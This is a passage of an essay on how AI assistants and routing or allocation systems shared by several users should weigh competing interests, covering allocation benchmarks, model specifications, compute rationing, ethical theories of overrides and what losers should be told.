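### Are language models utilitarian?

An assistant shared by several users has to allocate scarce resources among them, and when no operator has told it how, its own tendencies determine who loses. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to measure these tendencies in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, and concluded that most models are strongly utilitarian, meaning that they favour total output over equality.

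The study had 20 models from 2025 hand out tasks to 12 recipients of varying ability. Each of its 63 cases contained 50 mathematics problems or general-knowledge questions. Shi and colleagues scored the results in three ways:

- *Efficiency* is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them.
- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. It is 1 if everyone gets the same number and close to 0 if one recipient gets them all.
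- The *combined score* multiplies the two.

They also tested simple rules, such as choosing a recipient at random or always picking from those with the best record so far.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: favour equality | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: favour efficiency | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best combined score of any model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
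| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

(The combined scores differ slightly from the products of the other two columns, presumably because the study averages over many cases.)

The results look more like poor allocation than utilitarian allocation. Every model allocated less equally than random choice and at least slightly more efficiently, which is the basis for calling them utilitarian. But a utilitarian allocator should be good at maximising output, and the most efficient model gained only 40% of what the efficiency rule gained over random choice. Fifteen of the 20 models had a lower combined score than random choice. Grok 4 was both less equal and less efficient than the rule that favoured equality, so its allocation was worse under any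 weighting of the two goals.

Shi and colleagues offer evidence for this reading. They gave the allocators each recipient's public rating at the start, and several strong models kept relying on those ratings over the results that came in. The test may also have made learning unnecessarily hard, because an allocator's prompt kept only the three most recent turns while the efficiency rule ranked recipients on their whole record.

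The word "utilitarian" also fits the setup badly. Shi and colleagues treat each task as a work opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counts as better off. But if welfare is the number of tasks received, total welfare is the same however the allocator divides a fixed number of tasks, and a utilitarian would have no preference. The recipients were smaller language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so no person lost a job or a place in a queue, and the allocators had no individual needs to weigh.

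For an operator, the most important finding is probably that the models' priorities shifted easily. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening penalties for inequality raised the equality scores of ten tested models by 0.08 on average and lowered their efficiency by about 6 points. An operator who shortens a model's answers to save money could therefore unintentionally change who gets what.

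The simulations by Paliskara and colleagues give some indication of how models from 2026 allocate resources. Acting as the single agent for the software release, each Claude model ranked the fixes almost perfectly from descriptions alone. When allocating the larger and more complicated computing budget, Sonnet 5 achieved only a third of the possible value. Opus 5 spread results across the researchers more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models, so it seems operators still can't assume that all models share the same tendency.

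### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents say

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

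The chain settles disagreements between a user and a developer. If a developer's instructions reserve the last test machine for urgent fixes, a user with a minor fix can't override them. But two users of the same application rank equally, so the chain alone doesn't determine which of them should get the machine if the developer has given no instructions about it.

OpenAI is wary of models filling this gap by working out what would be best for everybody. In its earlier account of the Model Spec, it says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on moral questions on a very broad scale. That is a good reason for a model not to decide for itself how much weight to give each user's interests. It also strengthens the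 case for the developer to set those weights, because the model still has to give the machine to someone.

Mowshowitz reports that in the new version, users can explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which no user could set aside before. This could affect users who share resources, since cancelling a colleague's job to make room for one's own would presumably count as a side effect. The change may matter little in practice, because users could already permit a lot and the model is still instructed elsewhere in the document to minimise harm. Still, when several people share a system, the person making a request is a poor choice to decide how much harm to the others is acceptable.

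Anthropic's constitution for Claude dates from January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses it during training to criticise and revise its own responses. Under the constitution, businesses that build on Claude, called operators, can restrict what it does or change its defaults within Anthropic's rules, and users can direct it within those limits. When there are several users, an operator can tell Claude how to prioritise them and what authority each has. For example, one person might decide on a project's design and another on its budget.

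This covers the case that Yang and colleagues tested, in which somebody has already ranked the users, but it provides no formula for an operator who hasn't ranked them. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an account of good character. If two users want the same machine, a good character might help Claude notice that one of them has a deadline tonight, but the losing user, or an auditor, couldn't work out from that character how much weight the deadline should have had.

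The constitution lets an operator restrict Claude's help to users but not direct Claude to work against their basic interests. Overrides can be hard to place in either category. Declining to give someone the last appointment is a restriction, and an operator can ask for it. Recommending a slower route as though it were the fastest looks more like working against the user, although taking that route would delay the driver just as much, and help the same people, if the system had said it was slower. Whether an override counts as a restriction or as working against the user therefore depends partly on what the system tells the person who loses out.

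### Rationing the model itself

Each answer from a model uses computing time that another user could have had, so AI companies ration access. They limit how much each person can use, give priority to customers who pay more, and send some requests to smaller models that cost less to run. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT switched users to a smaller version of the model once they reached their limit.

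An invented example shows when such a switch is a true override. Suppose 120 requests arrive at a busy moment and the company has 100 units of computing capacity. The large model uses one unit per request and the small one a fifth of a unit. Half the requests are hard and half are easy, and their value to the user depends on which model answers:

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard request | 10 | 4 |
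| Easy request | 5 | 4.8 |

If everyone insists on the large model, it can answer only 100 of the 120 people. If places are drawn at random, the expected total value is 750. If the company instead sends 25 of the easy requests to the small model, all 120 people get answers and the total rises to 895. Each of those 25 users gets 0.2 less than under the unilateral baseline, but more than under the no-coordination baseline, where a five-in-six chance of an answer worth 5 is worth only about 4.2.

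The result depends on recognising which requests are easy. If five of the 25 are actually hard, the total is still 866, but each of those five users loses 6 and would have been better off entering the draw. Like the ambulance caller whom a dispatcher wrongly labels low priority, they suffer nearly all the harm from the system's mistakes.

The company might also send all 60 easy requests to the small model. That would free another 28 units and reduce the total value to users by 7. If other people are waiting for those units, this could be another override. If nobody is waiting, the only direct gain is the company's lower bill, so the decision only resembles an override. One way to tell which is happening is to see whether the switching stops when there is spare capacity, such as at four in the morning. The company can also pass its savings on to users through lower prices, but then it is selling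 a cheaper product and could offer it as one.

Usage limits protect occasional users from heavy ones. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025 after some subscribers had kept its coding tool running around the clock. Such a limit is simple to state and hard to evade without opening a second account, but it is only loosely related to how much one user harms others. A long job that runs overnight may delay nobody, while a short one at the busiest time of day can delay many people, yet a weekly allowance that treats all hours the same counts the long job more heavily. Counting use at busy times more heavily would work like a road toll set to match the delay each driver causes.

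Priority tiers shift waiting time from one person to another. If ten one-minute jobs are in a queue and a paying customer's one-minute job goes to the front, the customer saves ten minutes and the others lose one minute each, so the total waiting time is unchanged. The group benefits only if the customer's minutes matter more than the others'. Willingness to pay is some evidence of that, but it also reflects how much money people have. Companies that buy capacity for their own staff could avoid this problem by giving each team a budget of artificial money, as Feeding America does with food banks.

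Putting short jobs first can reduce total waiting without any information about urgency. Moving a one-minute job ahead of a thirty-minute one saves its owner 30 minutes and delays the other user by one minute. However, people with long jobs may wait indefinitely if short ones keep arriving, and they can avoid this by splitting a job into thirty pieces.

Users increasingly have agents compete for capacity on their behalf, and these agents can waste it by all making the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had 16 agents submit one job each to two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, so all the jobs could have been finished in two rounds. In one version, agents running on a small OpenAI model saw how many requests each server had received, and all 16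 chose A. The ten that A turned away all switched to B, which turned away eight, and those eight all went back to A, leaving two jobs unfinished after three rounds.

In another test, server A had recovered from a failure but the status report still listed it as down. Nine agents had jobs left and one round to finish them. When the researchers showed them evidence that A was working, all nine agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A. Six jobs succeeded, and server B went unused. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success, but any one agent could have made sure of succeeding by choosing B instead.

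Sending two of the agents to B would have raised every user's chances, to certainty for those two agents' users and to six in seven for the others. The system did not need to refuse anyone's best option, because the agents were not even acting in their own users' interests. Ezaki and colleagues found that giving each agent a different number, without telling it how to use the number, spread the requests across both servers and got more jobs done with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

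## When an override is justified

Better coordination among agents can help every user, but an override leaves someone worse off, so it must be justified. Lawyers, economists and philosophers argued about such choices long before software made them, in cases about trustees with several heirs, doctors with too few beds and rescuers who could not reach everyone.

### Loyalty to more than one person

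The simplest objection to overrides is that an assistant that presents itself as yours should act for you. The law calls someone with such a duty a *fiduciary*. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the standard American summary of agency law, under which a fiduciary relationship arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other accepts.

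Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a contract is not enough to protect an expert's client. The client cannot foresee every decision the expert will face or check the expert's work, so the law adds duties of loyalty and care. App users are in a similar position, since most never read the terms they accept. But fiduciary duties come with particular roles, and many companies that build AI products owe theirs mainly to shareholders. Whether the law should extend such duties to digital services is still disputed.

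Even a strict duty of loyalty leaves room for overrides when a fiduciary has several beneficiaries. A trustee owes them *impartiality*, which Benthall and Shekman describe as allowing unequal treatment as long as neither self-interest nor favouritism influences the decision. The purpose of the relationship guides how much weight each interest gets. An app that splits a hundred drivers between two roads at random would pass this test. An app that reserves the fast road for paying subscribers would probably fail, and one that sends drivers on a detour past a petrol station because the station pays for it would certainly fail.

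Lawyers work under a stricter rule. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.7, a lawyer may act for two clients with conflicting interests only if the lawyer can represent both properly and each gives informed consent in writing. Even with consent, the lawyer cannot represent both sides of the same lawsuit. A lawyer who cannot meet these conditions must turn a client away rather than weigh one client's gain against the other's loss. An agent that negotiates the price of a user's car resembles a lawyer, while a dispatch service resembles a trustee because everyone knows that it manages one fleet for a whole region.

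Doctors have argued for decades about which of these models fits them. In *The Doctor's Master* (1984), Norman Levinsky held that doctors must do everything that might benefit the patient in front of them, whatever it costs society. Peter Ubel replied in *Pricing Life* (2000) that doctors have to do some rationing at the bedside, because people writing rules elsewhere cannot tell which patients would gain very little from a treatment.

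One compromise is to separate ranking patients from advocating for them. In the UK's liver scheme, a national formula ranks the patients and each surgeon acts for their own. In the clinic simulation, agents that each served one patient could also work this way if they had a written rule. But loyal advocates will try to work the rule in their patients' favour, as American transplant centres may have done when they fitted more balloon pumps. Still, patients may find it easier to accept an impartial formula if they know that someone is on their side.

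### How much a loyal assistant would give away

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) argues that AI assistants should put their users first, and that an assistant could be more loyal than any doctor or lawyer because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. The paper also discusses an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his example, a user has accidentally booked dinner with both his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and the secretary-general, who is flying in. The assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

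Russell's solution is an assistant that considers the consequences for everyone. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's values, and most users care about other people. They suggest letting users set how much weight the assistant gives to others, above a required minimum.

The two-road example shows how much this could achieve. Suppose every driver's assistant counts a fraction *w* of the delay its user causes others, like α in the blended routing objective. Drivers then move to the narrow road until 0.6*x* × (1 + *w*) = 60, which gives *x* = 100/(1 + *w*):

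| Weight on others' minutes (*w*) | Drivers on the narrow road | Average trip | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 minutes | 0% |
| 0.1 | 91 | 55 minutes | 33% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 50.4 minutes | 64% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 46.7 minutes | 89% |
| 1 | 50 | 45 minutes | 100% |

Assistants that gave their own users ten times as much weight as anyone else would still achieve a third of the possible saving. Loyalty and coordination therefore conflict less than they seem to, provided that nobody sets the weight on other people's interests to zero. Selfish drivers would set it to zero, because they gain most when everyone else is considerate. A required minimum prevents this, but whoever chooses the minimum makes much the same decision as an operator who chooses an aggregate objective.

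### What everyone could expect beforehand

Another defence of overrides is that people would have agreed to the rule before they knew how it would affect them. The economist John Harsanyi built a moral theory on this idea. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a person choosing between two ways of organising a society of *n* people, with a 1/*n* chance of ending up in each person's place. A rational chooser picks the arrangement with the higher expected utility, which is also the one with the higher average utility because every place is equally likely.

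Suppose a navigation app's rule saves half a minute on every trip compared with the no-coordination baseline. In return, the app diverts one trip in 50, which costs that driver 5 minutes. The expected gain is 0.5 − 5/50 = 0.4 minutes a trip. A driver who makes 500 trips a year comes out 200 minutes ahead if the detours fall on everyone equally. But one trip in 50 is also the average if a tenth of the drivers face a detour on every fifth trip and the rest never do:

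| Rule | Drivers | Detours | Net gain per trip | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detours rotate | Everyone | 1 trip in 50 | 0.4 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Detours fall on a few | 90% | None | 0.5 minutes | 250 minutes |
| | 10% | 1 trip in 5 | −0.5 minutes | −250 minutes |

The average is 200 minutes under both rules. If utility rises in proportion to minutes saved, someone with an equal chance of being any driver would have no reason to prefer either rule. Actual drivers don't have an equal chance. Those who live beside a busy road can see that they will lose, and anyone diverted on more than one trip in ten loses, so the rule benefits everybody only if drivers take turns being diverted.

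Rotation also needs many trips to work. With random detours, about 2% of drivers who make a single trip end up 4.5 minutes worse off. After ten trips, about 1.6% are behind, and after 500 practically nobody is. A commuter can therefore count on the expected gain, while a tourist who gets the detour has no later trips to make up for it.

John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their place in society, but had them choose the arrangement with the best outcome for the worst-off. This rule, called *maximin*, clearly favours rotating detours. Harsanyi objects that it leads to absurd decisions elsewhere. In his example, a New Yorker with a tedious job is offered a wonderful one in Chicago, but would have to turn it down because the flight there could crash, however unlikely that was.

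Rawls also doubted that people should rely on probabilities for which they have no evidence. Harsanyi replies that they cannot avoid it, since planning for the worst outcome amounts to treating it as nearly certain. Much of this dispute doesn't apply to an app, because its operator has records of who got which detours. But those records may show a different problem, which is that the risks were never equal.

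### When a good bet for each is a bad plan for all

Expecting to gain may not be enough, even when everyone faces the same risk. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who are about to go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can choose one of two medicines to give them both. The first leaves each child with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second fully cures one child, chosen by chance, and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65.

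The second medicine is worth 0.825 to each child in expectation, so guardians who cared only about their own child would both choose it. But Teresa knows that one child will end up at 1 and the other at 0.65. If she would reject that outcome knowing that Bill would be worse off, and would also reject it knowing that Adam would be, then not knowing which child it will be gives her no reason to accept it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that when someone would make the same choice whatever the missing information was, they should make that choice now.

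Their argument assumes that Teresa gives extra weight to the child who ends up worse off, which Harsanyi's average does not. It also doesn't rule out every gamble. Rotating detours are acceptable, because even someone who knew next year's detours in advance would see that nearly every commuter gains. The principle gives no answer for exploration, because no single choice is right both when option B is good and when it is bad. The app would recommend B to everyone if it knew B was good, and to nobody if it knew B was bad.

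Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also argue that whether to take the gamble depends on who is deciding. Someone whom Adam and Bill had each hired to pursue their expected interests might have good reason to take it. Public officials also have a duty to distribute health fairly, so a small expected gain for everyone is not enough reason for them to take it. On this view, a navigation company has more freedom to rely on expected gains than NHS Blood and Transplant does.

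### Many small gains against one large loss

Under both Harsanyi's average and an app's total travel time, small gains to many people can outweigh a large loss to one. According to *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Rawls complained that utilitarians take a rule that makes sense for one person's choices and apply it to a whole society. Someone can sensibly accept an hour of pain today for many pleasant evenings later, but it is less clear that one person should suffer so that others can have pleasant evenings.

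Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, took this further than almost anyone by denying that there is a general duty to save the greater number. In his example, six people need a drug, but one of them, David, needs the whole supply and each of the others needs only a fifth of it. Taurek denies any general duty to save the five, though most people would save them. If David owned the drug, he could keep it, and if someone told him that five deaths were worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" A stranger with no ties to any of the six could flip a coin to decide whom to save.

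Taurek argues from what David may do with his drug to what a stranger should do with theirs. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions that step by asking whether there is a relevant difference between the person whose own interests are at stake and an outsider. An obvious difference is that people may put their own lives first, and an operator has no life at stake in the choice. Taurek also accepts that prior commitments can settle the matter. In his example, an army doctor has to give the army's drug to five soldiers and not to a friend. Ambulance services and organ agencies have such commitments to everyone they serve, so Taurek's argument applies to them less than it first appears to.

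T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) rejects adding up people's complaints in some cases, but still lets numbers matter in others. In one example, a technician is trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint comparable to his and the viewers cannot combine their complaints to match it.

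Alex Voorhoeve turned this intuition into a rule. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, named it "Aggregate Relevant Claims". It works in three steps:

1. Measure the strength of each person's claim, which is greater the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
2. Discard claims that are too weak compared with the strongest competing claim.
3. Choose the option that satisfies the largest total of the remaining claims.

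In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) argues that a weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. Someone facing paraplegia may use their own money to prevent it even if the money could save a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can outweigh a death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

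Voorhoeve developed the rule for health spending, but it also applies to detours. In the earlier example, eight drivers each lost 50 minutes on the long road so that 92 others could each save 4.8. Under the rule, those savings count only if a driver may keep 4.8 minutes when giving them up would spare a stranger 50. If a driver may not, the override is wrong however many drivers benefit. If the savings do count, they total 442 minutes against 400 lost, so the override still fails if the eight drivers' minutes deserve as little as 11% more weight because their trips are so much longer.

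A programmer would need a precise cutoff. If the software ignored any gain below a tenth of the largest loss, it would reject this detour, because 4.8 is 9.6% of 50. If the gain rose to 5.1 minutes, all 92 savings would count. Adding an option can also change the answer, even if nobody chooses that option. In one of Voorhoeve's examples, the rule favours saving a billion people from losing a finger over saving a thousand from paraplegia. If saving one person's life is added as a third option, losing a finger becomes irrelevant, so the rule favours preventing paraplegia and the one person still dies.

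Voorhoeve defends this by comparing it to a promise. Someone who has promised their spare room to a friend may not keep it empty for their own comfort, but may give it to a refugee. The promise still rules out keeping the room empty, even though the friend doesn't get it. This reply is plausible, but it means an auditor would need to know every option the system had.

A loss cap is easier to program but doesn't account for what others would gain. A 20-minute cap would stop a dispatcher from making a patient with a sprained ankle wait half an hour longer to save someone's life, while Voorhoeve's rule would allow it. Rotating detours need neither rule when each driver saves more time over a year than they lose, because nobody has to weigh one driver's five minutes against another's half minute.

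### A fair procedure for unresolved disagreements

An operator cannot wait for philosophers to agree. Norman Daniels and James Sabin faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when American health insurers were refusing to pay for treatments and patients doubted that they had any right to. Daniels and Sabin proposed four conditions for legitimate limits, which they called "accountability for reasonableness":

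- *Publicity*: the decisions and the reasons for them are public.
- *Relevance*: the reasons are ones that people who want to share resources fairly can accept as relevant.
- *Revision and appeal*: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- *Enforcement*: someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

Feeding America's food market met these conditions fairly well, but the liver scheme failed the one on appeals because it offered no way to contest a score. A driver sent on a two-minute detour hardly needs an appeal, but a neighbourhood that gets most of the detours should be able to challenge the rule.

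Putting the rule to a vote is not a substitute. In the example with 500 trips a year, 90% of drivers each gain 250 minutes if the same tenth always takes the detours and only 200 if the detours rotate, so a selfish majority would choose the unfair rule. The relevance condition is meant to stop this, because "someone else will bear it" is not a reason that the remaining tenth could accept. But people can disagree in good faith about which reasons are relevant, and an insurer could publish its reasons, hear every appeal and still have a bad policy.

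### What people approve and what they buy

Voorhoeve reports an online survey about which tradeoffs people accept. Its 532 respondents were mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought neither could, and only 4% gave the utilitarian answer that both could. The sample is far from typical of the public, but the public reacted similarly in Oregon in 1990, when there was outrage after officials ranked capping teeth above treating deadly appendicitis because it was more cost-effective.

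People's judgements also depend on whether they are choosing for society or for themselves. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about self-driving cars in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 out of 100 when they imagined a law requiring the sacrifice, and 59 without one.

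People who answer this way need not be hypocrites. Harsanyi distinguishes people's personal preferences, which favour themselves and those close to them, from the moral preferences they form by giving everyone equal weight. The first question concerned moral preferences and the others personal ones. For operators, the gap means that popular support for considerate routing won't stop drivers from leaving a considerate app for a competitor that offers each of them a faster trip.

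People may mind a two-minute detour much less than a car that might kill them. But they also seem wary of advisers who weigh everyone's interests, even when nobody's life depends on the adviser. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, reports four studies with 2,604 participants. People trusted human and AI advisers less when their advice was utilitarian, and they expected AI advisers to be utilitarian. People may therefore be suspicious of an operator before its system has overridden anyone.

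### Conditions for an override

These arguments suggest six conditions:

1. *The users really share something scarce.* Every position requires this, since otherwise refusing one person doesn't help another.
2. *Other principals benefit, and not merely the operator.* This follows from a trustee's duty of impartiality and from Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition.
3. *The individual loss is small or capped.* Scanlon and Voorhoeve give the strongest reasons for this, although Voorhoeve would allow a larger loss to prevent a much worse one. Harsanyi would require it only if it raised average utility.
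4. *The burdens rotate.* Without this, people who can foresee that they will lose have no reason to accept the rule. Harsanyi's imaginary chooser doesn't need it, but would prefer it if each further delay hurt more than the last.
5. *The operator has not sold the assistant as a personal advocate.* This comes from the duty of loyalty. Harsanyi could support it too, because having advisers whom people can trust to take their side may raise average utility.
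6. *No less costly means would work.* This might be a price, more capacity or better software.

Prices can work well for roads. In the two-road example, a toll worth 30 minutes on the narrow road would produce the best split without overrides. If the government divided the revenue equally, everyone would get back the equivalent of 15 minutes. All hundred drivers would then be as well off as with a 45-minute trip. Without the refund, none would gain. This assumes that everyone values a minute at the same amount of money. In practice, poorer drivers would choose the slow road more often, and the refund would only partly make up for that.

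The conditions apply to the four main systems as follows:

| Condition | Navigation | Ambulances | Exploration | Livers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scarcity | Road space | Free crews | Knowledge about untested options | Organs |
| Others benefit | Yes, unless detours are paid for | Yes | Yes, along with the operator | Yes |
| Small or capped loss | Usually a few minutes | Only if minor cases are classified correctly | Usually one poor choice | No, it can be fatal |
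| Burdens rotate | Only if the app tracks detours | Not for remote postcodes | Not if newcomers do most of the testing | No |
| Not sold as an advocate | Doubtful if it promises the fastest route | Yes | Doubtful if it says "recommended for you" | Yes, the surgeon is the advocate |
| Less costly means | Tolls with refunds | Moving idle crews, or hiring more | Better filters, volunteers | More donated organs |

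An override is easiest to defend in ambulance dispatch, when a minor case waits a few minutes so that a crew stays free for a likely cardiac arrest. The person who waits loses little, the crew may save a life, and callers know that the service serves everyone. The override is harder to defend when its only aim is to meet a response-time target, or when the same villages always wait.

In navigation, the positions disagree most about repeatedly sending the same people on detours. Someone who maximises the average can accept this. A trustee might also accept it if geography, not favouritism, determined who lost, but someone who requires that everyone actually benefits cannot.

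Exploration also raises the question of whether the system is using people. Harsanyi argues that refusing someone a resource that was never theirs doesn't treat them as a mere means, whereas using their body or mind for others' benefit without proper concern for them would. A driver kept off the narrow road is only refused such a resource, but a diner sent to an untested restaurant is closer to being used, because the app needs that person's experience to advise others. Asking for volunteers would remove most of the objection, though volunteers may have unusual tastes.

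Liver allocation doesn't meet the conditions that losses be small and rotate among people, but the service cannot avoid overrides, so the positions can only help it choose between rules. Suppose a 30-year-old would gain 31 years from a transplant, while a 60-year-old would gain 14 but will probably die sooner without one. If no second liver will come in time, maximising the average favours the younger patient, while a rule based on urgency favours the older one. Voorhoeve's rule counts both the size of the gain and how badly off each patient would otherwise be, so the answer depends on how much weight each factor gets. Taurek would allow a coin toss. Under any of these rules, the patient who loses may never get another turn, so an appeal is far more important here than for a driver on a slow road.

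## What the person who loses out should be told

Nobody can appeal against a detour they never noticed, and a driver on a slower route usually can't tell that a faster one existed. *Policy-level disclosure* means telling everyone the rule by which the system trades people off. *Decision-level disclosure* means telling a particular person that this decision went against their interest, and by how much. Rights to an explanation, an alternative or an appeal are separate again. For a driver whom an app has sent down Mill Road, the messages might look like this:

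| What the driver gets | Sample wording | What it lets the driver do |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | "Take Mill Road." | Follow the advice or ignore it |
| Policy-level disclosure | "On about one trip in 50, we suggest a route up to 3 minutes slower to reduce congestion for other drivers." | Decide whether to use the app, or campaign against the rule |
| Decision-level disclosure | "Mill Road will take you 2 minutes longer than Main Street would right now. We suggest it to reduce congestion for others." | Keep count of the losses and compare them with the promised limit |
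| Explanation | "Main Street is almost full, and one more car would delay the others by 6 minutes in total. We picked you at random." | Spot a mistake or an unfair reason |
| Alternative | "Tap here to take Main Street." | Avoid the loss |
| Appeal | "If your area gets too many detours, ask for a review. A person will reply within two weeks." | Get the decision or the rule changed |

An operator can provide some of these without the others. A navigation app's operator can include a button for the fastest route without telling users that the app ever suggests a slower one. An ambulance service can tell a caller that it is holding a crew back, but it may have no other crew to offer.

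Publishing the rule also doesn't show who loses out under it. Drivers who get more than their share of detours can find this out only if the app tells them each time it gives them one.

A message about a single decision has to state its baseline. In the example with a hundred drivers, an honest message to someone on the wide road would be: "This trip takes 60 minutes. If we made an exception for you alone, it would take 31. Without our app, everyone would need 60." Leaving out the last sentence makes it look as if the app wasted half an hour of the driver's time, while leaving out the second sentence hides the fact that the app refused the driver a faster option.

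### The case for telling drivers less

An operator can have an honest reason for telling drivers less, because information changes which roads they take. Das, Kamenica and Mirka show this in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* with an example in which 60 drivers choose between two roads. The highway is equally likely to be clear, with no delay, or under roadworks, with a 60-minute delay. The small road always has a 20-minute delay, plus 2 minutes for each driver on it.

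If the drivers know that the highway is clear, they all take it. If they know about the roadworks, they move to the small road until 20 of them are on it and both roads cause a 60-minute delay, so the small road helps nobody. The best split during roadworks puts only ten drivers on the small road, where the delay is 40 minutes.

| What the drivers learn | Drivers on the small road during roadworks | Delay on the small road during roadworks | Average delay over all days |
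|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Whether there are roadworks | 20 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| A private recommendation | 10 | 40 minutes | 28.3 minutes |

The last row describes an app that recommends the highway to everyone on clear days. On roadworks days, it picks ten drivers at random for the small road and still recommends the highway to the other 50. Any of those 50 could save 18 minutes by switching. But if the app told all 50 this, ten more would switch to the small road, the ten already there would lose 20 minutes each, and nobody would gain.

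Das and colleagues also show that no public announcement does better here than silence. An announcement gives everyone the same information, so drivers spread out until neither road is better. Only private recommendations can give drivers different information and keep some of them off the better road.

A similar argument applies to waiting lines. *Optimal Queue Design* (Che and Tercieux, 2023) proves that, under a mild condition, the best design is to serve people in order of arrival and tell them only whether to join and stay. Someone who learns they are far from the front may leave, but someone who knows only how long they have waited can reasonably think their turn is getting closer.

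### How much secrecy gains

In the two-road example, private recommendations save 1.7 minutes on an average trip, or about 6% of the delay. They do less well in a second example, where a shortcut attracts too many drivers. The best recommendations there achieve only about 30% of the possible improvement over full information, and some drivers sometimes do worse than if everyone had known the road conditions.

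*Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a laboratory experiment in which informing everyone was counterproductive at first. In the long run, people adjusted, and informing some or all of them worked better than informing nobody. The case for secrecy may therefore be weaker for commuters, who can learn from experience, than for people driving to a one-off event.

Drivers can also get around the secrecy by comparing recommendations on different phones. Suppose every car in the example carried two phones with independent recommendations, and the driver took the small road if either phone suggested it. About 18 drivers would then use it during roadworks, and more than two thirds of the saving would disappear. Das and colleagues think this problem is probably small, since people in the United States drive alone for most of the distance they travel, and an app could give the same advice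 to all phones in one car.

Competition is harder to avoid. A rival app can attract drivers by revealing the road conditions, even though everyone loses once all apps do so. In the model in *Strategic Information Platforms in Transportation Networks*, by Tavafoghi, Shetty and colleagues, competing navigation companies all end up disclosing everything for free, and drivers can be worse off than with a single company. An operator with most of the market has more freedom, which may be why Google could test detours in ten cities.

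### A public rule with private decisions

The app in the example could publish its whole rule, because the recommendations meet the obedience constraint. A driver told to take the highway can work out that the chance of roadworks is 5 in 11, since 60 drivers get this advice on a clear day and 50 on a roadworks day. The expected delay is 27 minutes on the highway and 31 on the small road, so following the advice is best. A driver told to take the small road knows there are roadworks and is glad to avoid them. The app only has to hide whether today is a roadworks day.

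One objection is that the app still takes advantage of the drivers' ignorance. The 50 drivers on the highway follow the advice only because they don't know what the app knows. The same is true of a diner who follows a recommendation without being told it is a trial.

But a person can have good reason to accept a rule that keeps them uninformed. Each driver in the example does better under this rule than if everyone knew the road conditions, and a driver who has read the rule can decide whether the benefit is worth sometimes being one of the 50. An operator who never published the rule can't use this defence, and it doesn't excuse false statements. Labelling the highway "fastest route" on a roadworks day would be a lie, but "recommended route" is honest as long as drivers know how the app chooses its recommendations.

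The driver also needn't stay ignorant. The app could send its decision-level message in the evening: "There were roadworks today. The other road would have saved you 18 minutes, and we kept it clear for ten other drivers." In the example, today's roadworks don't help predict tomorrow's, so the message wouldn't change anyone's route the next morning. If the roadworks lasted a month, the operator would have to wait until they were over to send it.

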